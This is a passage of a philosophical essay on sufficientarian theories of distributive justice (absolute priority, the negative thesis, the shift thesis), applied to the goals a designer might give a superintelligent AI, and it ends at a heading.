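Knight argues that absolute priority is excessive, even if the threshold matters. If the threshold is 100, absolute priority favours two people at 100 over one at 200 and one at 99. It also favours eleven people at 100 over ten at 200 and one at 99, and would still do so if there were billions of people at 200 instead of ten. In each case, one person gains a single unit and everyone else loses half of what they have.

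He also objects that absolute priority ignores responsibility. Suppose two groups of equal size started out with the same abilities. The "saints" worked hard at useful jobs, and the "sinners" idled or burned down their own houses. The saints deserve 200 and the sinners 90. We can give the saints 200 and the sinners 99, or the saints 100 and the sinners 200. Only the second option brings everyone to the threshold, so absolute priority requires it, even though the sinners end up with twice as much as the saints.

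Crisp's reply to Temkin offers a possible answer, which is that the spectator may feel less compassion, or none, for a man whose own choices caused his misery. But the formula contains only people's levels, so an AI that followed it would ignore how they got there. That may be good, because an AI that gave people less weight because of their faults would have to judge everyone's faults, and few people would want a superintelligence to do that.

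Knight's last objection concerns fairness among people who have enough. Absolute priority favours levels of (300, 100, 100) over (200, 200, 99), because 99 falls below the threshold. The AI would make this choice even if the second step of its objective favoured equality, since the first step settles it.

A defender of absolute priority can point to Crisp's chocolates example, in which we can either relieve ten people's pain or give thousands of others a small pleasure. Knight replies with the case of an airport that can either safely repair its shabbiest terminal or replace it. A new terminal would give ten million passengers a year shorter queues and nicer surroundings, but building it would probably cause a handful of serious injuries. Knight thinks building it is permissible. Most people would probably agree, but each worker faces only a small risk. Far fewer would accept the project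 if the airport knew in advance which workers would be hurt. Knight attributes this difference to a bias towards identifiable victims. Whether or not he is right, the case is better evidence about imposing risks than about what an AI should do when it knows who will lose.

Knight instead gives benefits below the threshold extra weight, which other considerations can outweigh, such as the total amount of benefit, the position of the worse off, and responsibility. But he shows that the weight must not be too large. Suppose the threshold is 100, and a unit below it is worth 101 while a unit above it is worth 1. Then levels of (200, 99) score 20,199 and levels of (100, 100) score 20,200, so (100, 100) ranks higher by one point, which is the result he set out to avoid.

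### Trivial benefits

Crisp could say Knight's single unit is too small to matter. If the difference between 99 and 100 is trivial, Crisp's principle gives the person at 99 no priority, and the person at 200 keeps what she has. Timmer uses the clause in the same way. In one of his cases, a vindictive person who is badly off releases a chemical that takes a year from the lives of a billion very well-off people. We can either restore their year or give him a brief pleasant smell. Timmer says the smell is trivial and so has no bearing on justice.

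The clause deals with the smell, but Knight points out that the difference between a trivial and a nontrivial benefit may be tiny. Suppose that anything under two units is trivial. A gain of 1.99 units below the threshold then has no priority, so a slightly larger gain above the threshold outweighs it, while a gain of two units below the threshold justifies any loss at all. Changing the two-unit cutoff only moves this jump. The clause also denies priority to people below the threshold when many of them could each gain a little. If a million of them could each gain one unit, none of them gets priority, because each benefit is trivial.

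For an AI that makes many decisions, there is a further problem, which neither Crisp nor Knight raises. Keep the threshold at 25 and treat one unit as trivial and two as nontrivial. One person is at 22 and another at 26. Compare three outcomes:

- X: (22, 26)
- Y: (21, 36)
- Z: (20, 46)

Choosing Y over X costs the first person only one unit, which is trivial, so the AI compares total welfare and prefers Y. For the same reason, it prefers Z to Y. But choosing Z over X costs her two units, which is not trivial, so absolute priority applies and the AI prefers X to Z. Its preferences are circular, and none of the three options is best. If the choices come one at a time, the AI takes one unit from her at each step, and absolute priority never applies even though her total loss is not trivial.

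A designer could prevent this by measuring every gain and loss from a fixed starting point. Starting from X, the AI would stop at Y. But if the starting point moved each day, she could still lose a unit a day. Even with a fixed starting point, others could lose any amount for a gain of two units.

Cato limits the sacrifice without creating a circle. He replaces the single threshold with a range, say from 10 to 50, and counts one outcome as better only if fewer people fall short at each threshold in the range. Moving from (9, 10,000) to (11, 11) is then no longer an improvement, because neither person would have enough at a threshold of 12, but moving to (51, 51) still is. The person below the range has to gain a great deal before the other must give up nearly everything. But the principle ranks neither (9, 10,000) nor (11, 11) as better, and doesn't rank them as equally good either, so it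 would give no guidance to an AI that had to choose between them.

Someone who accepts the Beverly Hills argument can also reject absolute priority. Benbaji (2006), in *Sufficiency or Priority?*, describes a weaker view on which priority shrinks steadily to nothing as people approach the threshold, and nobody above it gets any. An AI with that goal would not ruin a billion people to move someone from 9 to 9.001. But it would add up benefits above the threshold, so with enough well-off people it would give them Crisp's chocolates rather than relieve the ten people's pain.

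## No concern with distribution above the threshold

Suppose an AI has brought everyone up to the threshold. According to the negative thesis, no principle of distribution applies from then on, so one person may have a hundred times as much as another without anyone having a complaint of justice. Many philosophers find this the least believable part of sufficientarianism. Its best defenders begin by conceding much to their critics, including that inequality often does serious harm.

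### Inequality as a cause of having too little

Axelsen and Nielsen give the fullest defence in *Sufficiency as Freedom from Duress*. They define having enough as freedom from duress, meaning significant pressure in a central area of life that would stop any normal person from succeeding there. Central areas are those that matter in every human life, such as health, housing, education, critical thought, political freedom and respectful relations with others. To have enough, a person must be free from such pressure in every central area, so wonderful friendships don't make up for a lack of schooling. She needs only the opportunity to succeed, so she still has enough if she turns her opportunities down.

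How much is enough differs between areas. A decent level of housing or nutrition is enough regardless of what other people have. But status and political influence are positional goods, meaning the value of a person's share depends on how much others have. Axelsen and Nielsen imagine a society that gives one group of citizens a second vote. Everyone else keeps one vote but falls below the threshold, because their influence shrinks and the law now treats them as inferior decision-makers. The inequality matters because it pushes them below the threshold, not for its own sake.

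The same reasoning applies to an example of Temkin's, in which two people who have plenty apply for a job and the employer rejects one because of his race or religion. Temkin takes this to show that injustice remains among people who have enough. Axelsen and Nielsen reply that the rejected man doesn't have enough, because his money can't offset an attack on his standing.

This view challenges egalitarians. Sufficientarians already object to an inequality if it harms the health, standing or political voice of the people with less. An inequality without such effects is like the gap between someone in a decent apartment and someone with a mansion and a yacht. Axelsen and Nielsen argue that the person in the apartment has no claim to more, because a claim on other people needs grounds that those people can accept as relevant, and merely wanting something isn't enough.

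The challenge is good and probably explains away many egalitarian examples, but not Temkin's example of his two daughters. Becky lacks nothing central, yet Temkin still thinks it fairer that she should find the $20.

### Reasons that can run out

Nielsen also argues from the idea that people can meet some moral requirements in full. Casal (2024), in *Sufficiency, Nature, and the Future*, calls such requirements satiable. For example, our reason to feed a starving stranger weakens as he eats and ends when he has had enough. A requirement to increase welfare never ends, because there could always be more welfare. According to *Shielding Sufficientarianism from the Shift* (Nielsen, 2017), justice is concerned only with absolute deficiencies, some material, such as hunger and illness, and others social, such as oppression and discrimination. Once there are none left, justice requires nothing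 more.

But Casal notes that we might still have egalitarian, prioritarian or utilitarian reasons to benefit the stranger after he has eaten. To reach the negative thesis, Nielsen needs the further premise that only deficiency gives rise to claims of justice.

Nielsen supports this view by questioning the numbers in his opponents' examples. Shields compares a society in which six people are all at the threshold of 5 with one in which five of them are at 1,000 and the sixth is at 5. Nobody is worse off in the second society, yet a sufficientarian who gives no weight to anything above the threshold can't prefer it. Nielsen replies that a person at 5 has a stable income, good health, decent housing, an autonomous life and good schools for her children. He finds it meaningless to say that someone else has two hundred times as much of all that. A person could have two hundred times as much money,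 but critics of sufficiency are rarely concerned with money alone.

This is a good reason not to treat 1,000 as two hundred times 5, but it doesn't show that no life is better than one at 5. A superintelligence could also make much better lives possible. In *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), an essay series written partly with Fin Moorhouse, the philosopher William MacAskill imagines some people living short, natural lives while others live extraordinarily long and wonderful ones with enhanced or digital minds. If one person has eighty healthy years and another has eight thousand, the difference is real and has little to do with money. Nielsen could still say that the first person has no claim to the extra years, but that is much harder to accept than his verdict on yachts.

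### Casal's indifference objection

Frankfurt and Crisp make the negative thesis look reasonable by comparing the rich with the very rich. Casal replied in 2007 that anyone who accepts it must be equally unconcerned about the gap between the super-rich and people who have only just enough. This is known as the indifference objection. Farrelly reports in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?* (2007) that Casal concluded that sufficiency principles can supplement principles of equality and priority but can't replace them. In her 2024 article, Casal calls the objections to the negative thesis "decisive" when the thesis is applied within a single generation.

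Shields makes the same point with taxes. Suppose the threshold is 10, one person is at 20, another is at 1,000, and the state needs to raise six units. It could take them from the first person, who would fall to 14, or from the second, who would fall to 994. Both people have enough either way, so the negative thesis gives no reason to prefer the second tax. Most people would think the second tax is obviously fairer. This is one reason Shields prefers the shift thesis.

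Axelsen and Nielsen reply that Casal's comparison brings to mind a Rockefeller living among destitute people. In today's societies, wealth buys political influence, status and better health care, and people with little money often lack all three. If everyone were free from duress, the person just above the threshold would have enough of all three. They add that if wealth's effects on status and influence could not be removed, the poorer person might still be under duress, and the inequality would then be objectionable under their principle.

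They could try to answer Shields in the same way, by saying that a state that taxes the poorer person and spares the richer one treats the poorer person with contempt. But the tax is an insult only if it is already unfair, so a sufficientarian who sees nothing unfair in it can't explain why the poorer person should feel insulted.

Evidence about health suggests that inequality may harm people well above any plausible poverty line. Deveaux describes the first Whitehall study, which began in 1967 and followed more than 18,000 British civil servants. Men in the lower grades had three times the rate of heart disease of men at the top, although none of them was poor. Lifestyle factors such as smoking and obesity accounted for about a third of the variance in death rates from heart disease. The researchers attributed the poorer health of lower-grade staff to chronic stress and lack of control over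 their work. Deveaux also cites Karlsson and colleagues, who estimated that reducing UK income inequality to the Danish level would be associated with a five-percentage-point rise in the share of people reporting very good health.

Deveaux acknowledges that researchers still disagree about how to separate the effects of income inequality from those of factors such as education. The Whitehall findings also concern rank at work more than wealth. A sufficientarian can therefore count low control as a deficiency and keep the negative thesis. But if people at each rank are less healthy than those one rank above, the harm doesn't stop at any rank below the top, and the threshold has to move close to the top.

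### Setting the threshold high or low

Nielsen describes a dilemma about where to put the threshold. If it is as low as basic needs, a sufficientarian must ignore the difference between a billionaire and someone with just enough food and shelter. If it is as high as full contentment, mild dissatisfaction counts as a deficiency along with hunger, which makes hunger seem less urgent than it is. A high threshold also leaves almost nobody with enough, so the negative thesis hardly ever applies. Widerquist argues that the hardest cases then use up all the resources that might have gone to other people.

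Huseby tries to avoid the dilemma with two levels. Hickey (2023), in *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views*, explains that on Huseby's account the level people most urgently need to reach may be far below the level at which concerns of justice end. People between the two levels still have claims, which take absolute priority over the claims of anyone above the higher level.

Suppose the lower level is 10, the higher is 100, and four people are at (10, 10, 10, 1000). If an AI can move units freely, it takes 270 from the fourth person, leaving her at 730, and brings everyone else to 100. That seems much better than ignoring the gap. But people who are already comfortable now get absolute priority, however much anyone above 100 loses.

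Abundance weakens one side of the dilemma, because a superintelligence might put even a high threshold within reach by giving everyone excellent food, housing and medicine. It couldn't provide positional goods in the same way, because no increase in production can give everyone higher status than everyone else. Hickey cites competition for these goods as one reason people's wants are likely to exceed any supply of resources.

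### Withholding judgement

A sufficientarian may also decline to say whether inequality above the threshold matters. Vandamme, in *Why not More Equality?*, distinguishes agnosticism about such inequality from indifference to it. Frankfurt is indifferent, because he thinks these inequalities are not unjust. An agnostic doesn't know whether they are unjust, or prefers not to say, and Vandamme places Shields in this group. There are practical reasons to be agnostic. Deprivation is more urgent, people are more likely to agree that everyone should have enough than that everyone should have equal shares, and getting everyone to the threshold would be a great achievement in itself.

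The agnostic's theory of justice is therefore only partial. Vandamme compares it to feminism, which identifies one kind of injustice and can form part of many wider theories. He also warns against assuming that the question will never arise in practice because ending deprivation will take centuries. That assumption would be especially unsafe with a superintelligence, which might end deprivation much sooner.

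Vandamme is also suspicious of indifference because people who have more than enough may find it convenient to believe that others need only enough. The people who choose a superintelligence's goal may well have more than enough themselves.

An AI that is indifferent to what people have above the threshold has no reason to protect it, but one that is unsure whether this surplus matters has reason not to destroy it or let anyone seize it permanently, because either would settle the question before people had answered it.

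### Three goals an AI could be given

A designer who accepts the negative thesis still has to decide what the AI should do when nobody is below the threshold. At least three goals fit the thesis, some more closely than others. The consequences described below follow from the goals, and no defender of the thesis proposes them.

A capped AI gives no value to anything above the threshold. It maximises the sum of min(uᵢ, θ), which counts each person's level uᵢ only up to the threshold θ. This is upper-limit sufficientarianism with a linear measure of shortfall.

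Once the shortfall is zero, a maximising AI maximises the total above the threshold, the sum of uᵢ − θ, regardless of how evenly people share it.

A hands-off AI keeps people from falling below the threshold and otherwise does nothing, so what happens above it is up to them.

With the threshold at 10, nobody falls short in any of these three outcomes:

| Levels | Sum of min(uᵢ, 10) | Total above 10 |
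|---|---|---|
| (10, 10, 12, 40) | 40 | 32 |
| (10, 10, 10, 10) | 40 | 0 |
| (10, 10, 10, 1000) | 40 | 990 |

The capped AI ranks all three equally. The maximising AI chooses (10, 10, 10, 1000). The hands-off AI chooses none of them and accepts whichever one people bring about.

The capped AI is indifferent between keeping the surplus and destroying it. If it turned (10, 10, 12, 40) into (10, 10, 10, 10), two people would lose 32 units between them and its score would stay the same. Unlike an egalitarian, the capped AI counts this levelling down as neither good nor bad, so any other consideration can determine whether it does it. If dismantling people's luxuries yielded a little more material to hold in reserve against future shortfalls, the AI would dismantle them.

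Few sufficientarians want this. Axelsen and Nielsen agree that, other things being equal, a happy society is better than an unhappy one, although they don't regard happiness as a matter of justice. Casal notes that letting people use surplus resources as they like doesn't require letting them destroy those resources wantonly. But these views depend on values besides sufficiency, which a designer would have to add to the AI's goal. Nielsen treats outcomes like these as incomparable rather than equally good, but this makes little practical difference, because the AI still has no reason to leave the surplus alone.

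The maximising AI would never waste the surplus, but it might give all of it to one person. Suppose four people are at the threshold of 10 and there are 900 units of resources to distribute. Three of them gain one unit of welfare from each unit of resources, and the fourth gains 1.1. Equal shares would bring them to (235, 235, 235, 257.5), a total of 922.5 above the threshold. The AI would instead give everything to the fourth person, which brings her to 1,000 and the total to 990. It would also take anything people already have above 10 whenever someone else could gain more from it.

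A utilitarian would reply that people usually gain less from each extra unit of resources as they get more, so the AI would spread resources widely. That is often true, though Frankfurt denied that it always is. An AI that could alter people's minds might also find it easier to create someone whose gains never diminish. This goal also fits the negative thesis only loosely, because a rule that gives resources to whoever gains most is a principle for distributing them.

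The hands-off goal seems the safest of the three because it limits what the AI does. Casal describes a similar position without endorsing it. On this view, there may be reasons for equality once everyone has enough, but they are too weak, or too few people share them, to justify coercion.

However, the AI can't avoid influencing what happens above the threshold. It might lift the poorest people with a technology that everyone shares or with one that a single person owns. Both methods would bring everyone to at least 10, but the first could lead to (10, 10, 12, 40) and the second to (10, 10, 10, 1000). The AI must choose a method, and its goal gives it no reason to prefer either. It must also decide what to do when someone above the threshold asks for help. If it helps everyone who asks, the people with the most ambitious requests may end up with nearly everything. If it refuses, it withholds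 benefits that might leave nobody worse off.

### Domination among people who have enough

Suppose the person at 1,000 buys the land, the newspapers and the companies where everyone else works. The others all still have good food, housing and health care, and are at 10 or above. But the owner decides where they work, what they read and, in practice, who wins elections. The hands-off AI lets this happen because nobody is below the threshold. The capped AI and the maximising AI have no reason to object either.

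A designer could make freedom from domination part of having enough. There would then be two thresholds, one for material welfare and one for freedom from domination, and the AI's work would be finished only when everyone had reached both. By this standard the rich man's neighbours would not have enough, so the AI would have to help them. Axelsen and Nielsen's account already allows for this, and Nielsen lists domination among the deficiencies that justice must eliminate.

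This solves the problem in the example, but the AI is no longer very hands-off. If only actual interference counts as domination, the AI must wait until the rich man uses his power, and by then what he has done may be hard to undo. If the power to interfere at will also counts, the AI must act earlier. It must watch every large fortune and either stop the owner from turning money into power or take some of the money away.

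Axelsen and Nielsen accept that some goods require equal or nearly equal shares. They raise the worry that their view is an "egalitarian wolf in sufficientarian sheep's clothing", and reply that unequal shares of other goods can still be perfectly just. How much inequality this allows depends on how completely the AI can separate wealth from power. Mansions and yachts are harmless if the separation is complete, but otherwise the AI may have to keep people's wealth nearly equal, and the negative thesis would then permit very little that an egalitarian would forbid.

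The AI's own power is another difficulty, which these philosophers had no reason to consider. An AI that can keep everyone at the threshold and break up any fortune has more power over people than the rich man does. If the power to interfere at will counts as domination, everyone is below the threshold while such an AI exists, and it can meet its goal only by giving people real control over it. A designer might welcome that, but would have to specify in the goal that domination by the AI counts. Otherwise the AI could protect people from one another while dominating them all itself.

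### A ceiling as well as a floor

Another way to limit domination is to limit wealth directly. Ingrid Robeyns introduced the term limitarianism for the view that it is impermissible to have too much of certain goods. Hickey argues that sufficientarians have good reasons to accept an upper limit as well as a threshold. They can then object to the gap between someone with $15,000, just above the threshold, and someone with $1,000,000, while ignoring the gap between $60,000 and $65,000.

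Limitarians have relied mainly on two arguments. The first is that money above the limit does little for its owner and could meet other people's urgent needs. This argument is much weaker once everyone has enough. The second is that very rich people turn their wealth into political power, for example through lobbying and campaign spending, and so deprive everyone else of an effective political voice. This can remain true however well off everyone else is, so it is the better argument for a limit on wealth in a world of abundance.

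Hickey also suggests that the threshold itself may imply a limit. If ten people share thirty units and each is entitled to two, nobody can have more than twelve, because the other nine need eighteen. But this limit only reflects how much is left after everyone has received their share. It gives no reason to object to one person having the entire surplus, and it rises indefinitely as abundance grows.

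He doubts that growth alone would end scarcity, since many needs remain unmet and people want so much. Even if it did, he thinks people should not simply abandon the rules that made this success possible. He also questions Crisp's Beverly Hills case. Principles of justice are usually meant for moderate scarcity, but in Crisp's example there is plenty for everyone. Our lack of concern about the wine may therefore be weak evidence about whether inequality matters where resources are scarcer.

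A ceiling of 100 would rule out (10, 10, 10, 1000) but would not decide between the other two outcomes. The designer would have to apply it to wealth rather than welfare, because a ceiling on welfare would require the AI to make very happy people less happy. A limit on wealth is easier to check than a rule against domination, but cruder. It would forbid a large fortune that gave its owner no power over anyone, and it would not stop someone from dominating others through public office or special access to the AI.

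### Futures that are only good enough

A goal that ends at the threshold may also forgo most of the good that a superintelligence could do. MacAskill's *Better Futures* makes the fullest recent case for this concern, although it is not aimed at sufficientarianism. He puts the chance that humanity survives this century above 80 per cent, but expects the future, if we survive, to be less than 10 per cent as good as the best futures we could achieve. On those figures, removing the remaining risk to survival would gain at most 2 per cent of the best future's value (20 per cent of 10 per cent). Making the future as good as possible if we survive would gain 72 per cent (80 per cent of 90 per cent), 36 times as much.

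MacAskill and Moorhouse describe what they call a common-sense utopia, where a hundred billion people live at any time, all wonderfully happy, at peace, and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Almost any sufficientarian would say that these people have enough. But MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that this future might still lose most of its potential value, for instance because it is small compared with a civilisation that fills the galaxy, or because people mistreat digital minds without realising it.

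They illustrate the danger by supposing that the value of a future is the product of several factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, each factor averages 0.5, but the expected value of the future is only about 0.03, because one low factor makes the whole product low. This result depends on multiplying the factors. If value were their average, the expected value would be half that of the best future, and a single low factor would do much less damage.

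The capped AI would rate the common-sense utopia as perfect as long as everyone in it has enough. The maximising AI would keep trying to increase welfare. If it also counted the welfare above θ of every new person it created, it would try to create a vast population too. The hands-off AI would leave the choice to people, who might never make that choice.

A sufficientarian can object to the way MacAskill and Moorhouse measure value. They say a future has less than half the value of the best one if a 50–50 gamble between the best future and extinction would be better than getting the lesser future for certain. This assumes that we can rank every pair of prospects, which Nielsen denies because he thinks outcomes above the threshold are incomparable. MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly leave such views aside, though they don't call them unreasonable. But rejecting their measure doesn't help a designer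 much, because an AI that can't compare two futures has no reason to choose the one in which everybody is better off.

The gambles are hard to accept. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that, if they are right, we should hope for a 60 per cent chance of a near-best future and a 40 per cent chance of extinction rather than the certainty of many futures that seem truly wonderful. They add that hoping for an outcome doesn't make it right to choose it. A sufficientarian may reasonably think that an earlier step in the argument is mistaken, since the alternative to the gamble is a world where everyone has a good life.

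She can also say that losing much of this value harms nobody. If humanity never fills the galaxy, the people who would have lived there never exist, and none of them has too little of anything. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about scale, but it doesn't address the possibility that existing people could have had much longer or richer lives.

Some people would not regard a larger civilisation as an improvement. Casal defends a version of sufficientarianism on which, once everyone has enough, people lose their best justification for harming nature and other species further. An AI with this goal would stop expanding once everyone had enough, which is when the maximising AI would expand fastest. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that some environmentalists would regard widespread settlement of other star systems as a moral catastrophe.

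MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry about who would own a very rich future. If whoever reaches other star systems first may keep them, a tiny number of people could control almost all the resources that humanity will ever have. Everyone else might still live in great comfort on Earth. They worry that moral diversity would suffer, and that the first settlers might be able to keep their holdings forever. Dividing the resources equally among everyone alive at the time wouldn't necessarily be better, since some people would waste their shares or use them to do harm.

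The hands-off AI would let whoever was fastest take everything, provided nobody fell below the threshold. MacAskill thinks we know too little about the best possible future to commit to any particular vision of it. He would rather aim for a state he calls viatopia, in which many futures remain open and people choose between them after careful thought. Someone who accepts the negative thesis can support this too. She may think justice doesn't require dividing the stars equally and still want the AI to prevent anyone from making an unequal division permanent.

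## Less weight, but some, above the threshold

Under absolute priority, preventing even a tiny shortfall justifies any loss to people above the threshold. Under the negative thesis, the distribution of benefits above the threshold doesn't matter. Someone can reject both and still think the threshold matters, by holding that a benefit above it counts for less than the same benefit below it. Knight's extra weight for benefits below the threshold is one version of this view, and the shift thesis is a more general one.

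### What shifts at the threshold

Saying that the nature of our reasons changes at the threshold is only shorthand for the shift thesis. Shields needs a technical version to separate his view from prioritarianism, and *Reply to Critics* (2017) gives one. In this version, our reasons for giving a person more have a marginal weight, and the rate at which that weight changes jumps when she reaches the threshold.

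The function v(u) gives the moral value of a person's being at level u. The marginal weight is the value of giving her a little more, which is the slope of v, written v′. The rate of change of that slope, v″, is how fast the marginal weight rises or falls as she becomes better off. The thesis is that v″ jumps at θ. If a prioritarian uses the square root for v, the slope keeps falling as u rises, and v″ never jumps.

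A simple drop in slope is one way to satisfy the thesis. Suppose each unit counts for 14 below level 10 and for 1 above it. Then v′ falls from 14 to 1 at the threshold, and v″ is zero on either side but undefined there.

But the thesis doesn't require a person's importance to fall suddenly when she reaches the threshold. Suppose instead that a further unit has weight 15 − u for a person at level u below 10, and weight 5 for anyone at 10 or above. The weight is 5.1 at 9.9 and 5 at 10, so it doesn't drop suddenly. Only its rate of decline changes, from one point per unit to zero, and this is also a shift.

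### Where a shift could come from

Shields describes two ways a shift could arise. In the first, one of our reasons to benefit a person is satiable, so it stops applying once we have satisfied it. Other reasons may remain, so the total weight can fall without reaching zero.

In the second, there are two competing reasons, and neither ever runs out. One weakens as the person gets more, and the other always has the same weight, which is 5 in his example. The weakening reason determines what we should do until she reaches the threshold, where the two have equal weight, and the constant reason determines it above that level.

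His main example of a satiable reason concerns autonomy. He argues that we have such a reason to secure for everyone the social conditions of freedom, under which people can hold their beliefs freely. Mills (2017) notes that the argument draws on Rawls's idea that people have a higher-order interest in the conditions that secure their freedom and equality as moral persons. Shields uses the principle to justify compulsory schooling to families who would opt out on grounds of welfare. A child might be just as happy without school but still lack what she needs to form her own beliefs. Once she has it, this reason is satisfied, though there may be other reasons to educate her further.

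Shields explains what makes a parent good enough by weighing competing reasons. Parents have an interest in raising their children, but a child's interest in a good upbringing often outweighs it. A parent can therefore be worse than the best available alternative and still be good enough, as long as the child's loss doesn't outweigh her own interest in parenting. This threshold rises as the alternatives improve. Shields doesn't consider AI, but if a superintelligence could raise children far better than people can, few parents would be good enough by his reasoning, unless being raised by a machine were itself bad for a child.

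### The weighted objective

Shields doesn't say which principle should apply above the threshold. The simplest way to complete the view as a goal for an AI is to count all units above the threshold equally, and to count each unit below it w times as much:

maximise the sum of v(uᵢ), where v(u) = wu up to θ, and v(u) = wθ + (u − θ) above θ

In the four-person example, option A adds one unit below the threshold, worth w, and option B adds six, worth 6w. Option C adds 78 units above the threshold, worth 78. So B beats C only if w exceeds 13.

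| w | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 78 | C |
| 5 | 5 | 30 | 78 | C |
| 13 | 13 | 78 | 78 | B or C |
| 14 | 14 | 84 | 78 | B |
| 100 | 100 | 600 | 78 | B |

When w is 1, the AI is a utilitarian. As w grows, it behaves more and more like an AI that gives absolute priority to people below the threshold. For any fixed list of options, a large enough w makes the two AIs choose identically, but no single w does this for every list. If C gave the two best-off people a million units each, w would have to exceed 333,333 for the AI to choose B. A superintelligence would probably keep finding options that its designer never listed, and a w that was large enough for the original list might be too small for those.

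The result also depends on the threshold. If w stays at 14 and θ rises from 10 to 13, B is still worth 84. But the person at 12 is now below the threshold, so her first unit under C counts for 14. This makes C worth 91, and the AI switches to C. A designer who raised the threshold to be more generous would therefore cause the AI to pass over the person at 2.

All this assumes that 78 units above the threshold are a real quantity, which Nielsen doubts. Shields replies that if we can represent people's advantages with numbers, the numbers are no illusion, and if we can't, it is unclear how anyone can be better or worse off than anyone else. He finds it odd to accept numbers below the threshold and reject them above it. His reply overlooks that we can often tell that one life is better than another without being able to say how much better. The AI needs amounts to apply the weighted objective,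 and a designer who shares Nielsen's doubt has no way to supply them.

### The overlap with prioritarianism

If w is finite, the view may no longer be distinct. Segall, in *What is the Point of Sufficiency?*, sets aside versions without absolute priority for this reason. These versions give more weight to a benefit to someone below the threshold than to an equally large benefit to someone above it, but egalitarians and prioritarians do that too.

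Shields uses his technical definition to distinguish sufficientarianism from standard prioritarianism, in which weights decline without any discontinuity. Timmer's priority claim also distinguishes the two views, since prioritarians reject it.

The two views can also lead to different choices. An AI with the weighted objective values a unit for the person at 2 and a unit for the person at 9 equally, while a prioritarian AI favors the person at 2. Valuing them equally is hardly an advantage, and a designer could remove this difference by making v concave below the threshold too. A prioritarian could also use a smooth curve whose slope falls from 14 to 1 between 9.99 and 10.01. Because the slope changes continuously, the curve doesn't satisfy the shift thesis, but an AI that followed it would make almost exactly the same choices as one with the weighted objective.

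A designer who draws such a curve has to explain why the weight should fall so steeply at 10, whichever of the two names they give it.

### Segall's search for a value

Segall argues that sufficientarians cannot explain their claim that an outcome is better because more people have enough, or because people are less far below the threshold. He asks whom the outcome is better for.

The obvious answer is the people who receive the benefits. In an example he adapts from Paul Weirich, a spoonful of caviar would give a wealthy enthusiast and a hungry homeless person the same satisfaction. Sufficientarians would give it to the homeless person, and the size of the benefit can't explain why.

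The virtue of the giver can't explain it either, because sufficientarians also think the outcome is better when a man rises above the threshold by striking gold, and nobody has shown him any compassion. Nor can the good of the group. With the threshold at 20, Segall says, all sufficientarians prefer levels of (21, 22) to (19, 25), though the total falls from 44 to 43. (This isn't quite true of the weighted objective, which agrees only if w is more than 2.)

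He concludes that the view must rest on an impersonal value, one that can make an outcome better without making it better for anyone. Egalitarians have such a value in equality, and prioritarians have one in priority for the worse off. He then looks for a value that would support a threshold:

- Priority for the worse off does not single out any level.
- Desert has nothing to do with having enough.
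- There is no special virtue in bringing about an outcome that is better for nobody.
- Autonomy looks more promising, but he finds it unclear why it should matter apart from the good it does people.
- Fairness would serve only if sufficientarians could first explain why it has anything to do with the threshold.

Finding nothing else, he calls the view groundless.

Segall limits this conclusion to claims about how good outcomes are, and he doesn't dispute here claims about what people owe one another. That leaves Shields a good reply, because his argument from autonomy concerns reasons of justice. On this argument, we owe each person the social conditions of freedom, and once she has them we have met that obligation. Shields doesn't need to show that autonomy makes the world impersonally better.

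This reply doesn't transfer easily to an AI. An AI that maximises the sum of v(uᵢ) ranks outcomes by how good they are, which is the kind of ranking Segall criticises. To rely on the reply, a designer would have to build an AI that treats ensuring each person has enough as a separate duty to that person. Such an AI couldn't simply add everyone's levels together, because a gain to one person doesn't fulfil its duty to another.

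Timmer replies to a related objection, that no threshold exists at which people's claims suddenly lose their force. He distinguishes natural thresholds, which are facts that can be discovered, from political ones. The amount of money a person is actually content with would be a natural threshold. A political threshold only needs to be part of the most plausible account of what people owe one another. Rawlsians put basic liberties before equal opportunity without claiming that this ranking is a law of nature. Claims suddenly lose force in their view too, because a person whose basic liberties are secure may have to give up opportunities for someone whose liberties are not.

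The comparison shows that other views face the same objection. It doesn't show that the most plausible account contains a threshold, and Timmer concedes that a utilitarian who measures a single good can still raise the objection. Shields's appeal to competing reasons is a better defense, because anyone who accepts both reasons must accept the point where they cross, and the weight doesn't drop suddenly there. But the threshold then has less effect on what the AI chooses. With weights of 15 − u below 10 and 5 above it, B is worth 60 and C is worth 390, so the AI chooses C.

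### Several thresholds, or a vague one

Benbaji also defends priority for the badly off, and one formulation of his view comes close to the weighted objective. He holds that benefiting a person has special importance only if she is badly off, and that utilitarianism should settle conflicts among people on the same side of that threshold. Segall takes special importance to mean absolute priority, because he thinks the view would otherwise be prioritarian. Timmer and Cato read Benbaji as rejecting absolute priority. In Cato's summary, the weight of a benefit changes at each of several thresholds, which makes the view almost the same as prioritarianism.

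A second threshold can work against the worst off, here the person at 2, because it gives more weight to gains by people who are only moderately well off. Suppose each unit has weight w below 10, weight 4 between 10 and 50, and weight 1 above 50. B is still worth 6w. Under C, the person at 12 gains 28 units in the middle range, and the person at 40 gains 10 there and 40 above it. C is worth 112 + 40 + 40 = 192, so B beats it only if w exceeds 32.

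Casal and Huseby each use two thresholds but, as Cato reads them, give absolute priority at only one. For Casal this is the lower threshold, and people between the two get some extra weight. Cato objects that such views still allow extreme sacrifices. He illustrates this with his own rule, which gives absolute priority at both thresholds. With thresholds at 10 and 50, the rule compares outcomes by the number of people below 10 and, if that is tied, by the number below 50. Under this rule, moving two people from (49, 10,000) to (51, 51) is an improvement. An AI with the three weights would refuse to make this change, because it would count the poorer person's gain as 5 and the richer person's loss as 9,949.

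Cato's range of thresholds addresses a different problem, the vagueness of "enough". He suggests that between 10 and 50 it may be neither true nor false that a person has enough, so he ranks one outcome above another only if every threshold in the range gives that ranking. His rankings never form a cycle, but the wider the range, the more pairs of outcomes they leave unranked. Combined with the weighted objective, his approach leaves B and C unranked when w is 14, because B ranks higher if the threshold is 10 and C ranks higher if it is 13.

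A designer who needed an answer could average over the range. If every threshold from 10 to 50 counts equally, the weight of a unit declines steadily from 14 at level 10 to 1 at level 50. Within the range the AI is then a prioritarian, although by Shields's definition there are still shifts at 10 and 50, where the decline begins and ends. Averaging also treats vagueness as uncertainty about where the true threshold lies, but on Cato's account there may be no true threshold.

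### Prospect utilitarianism

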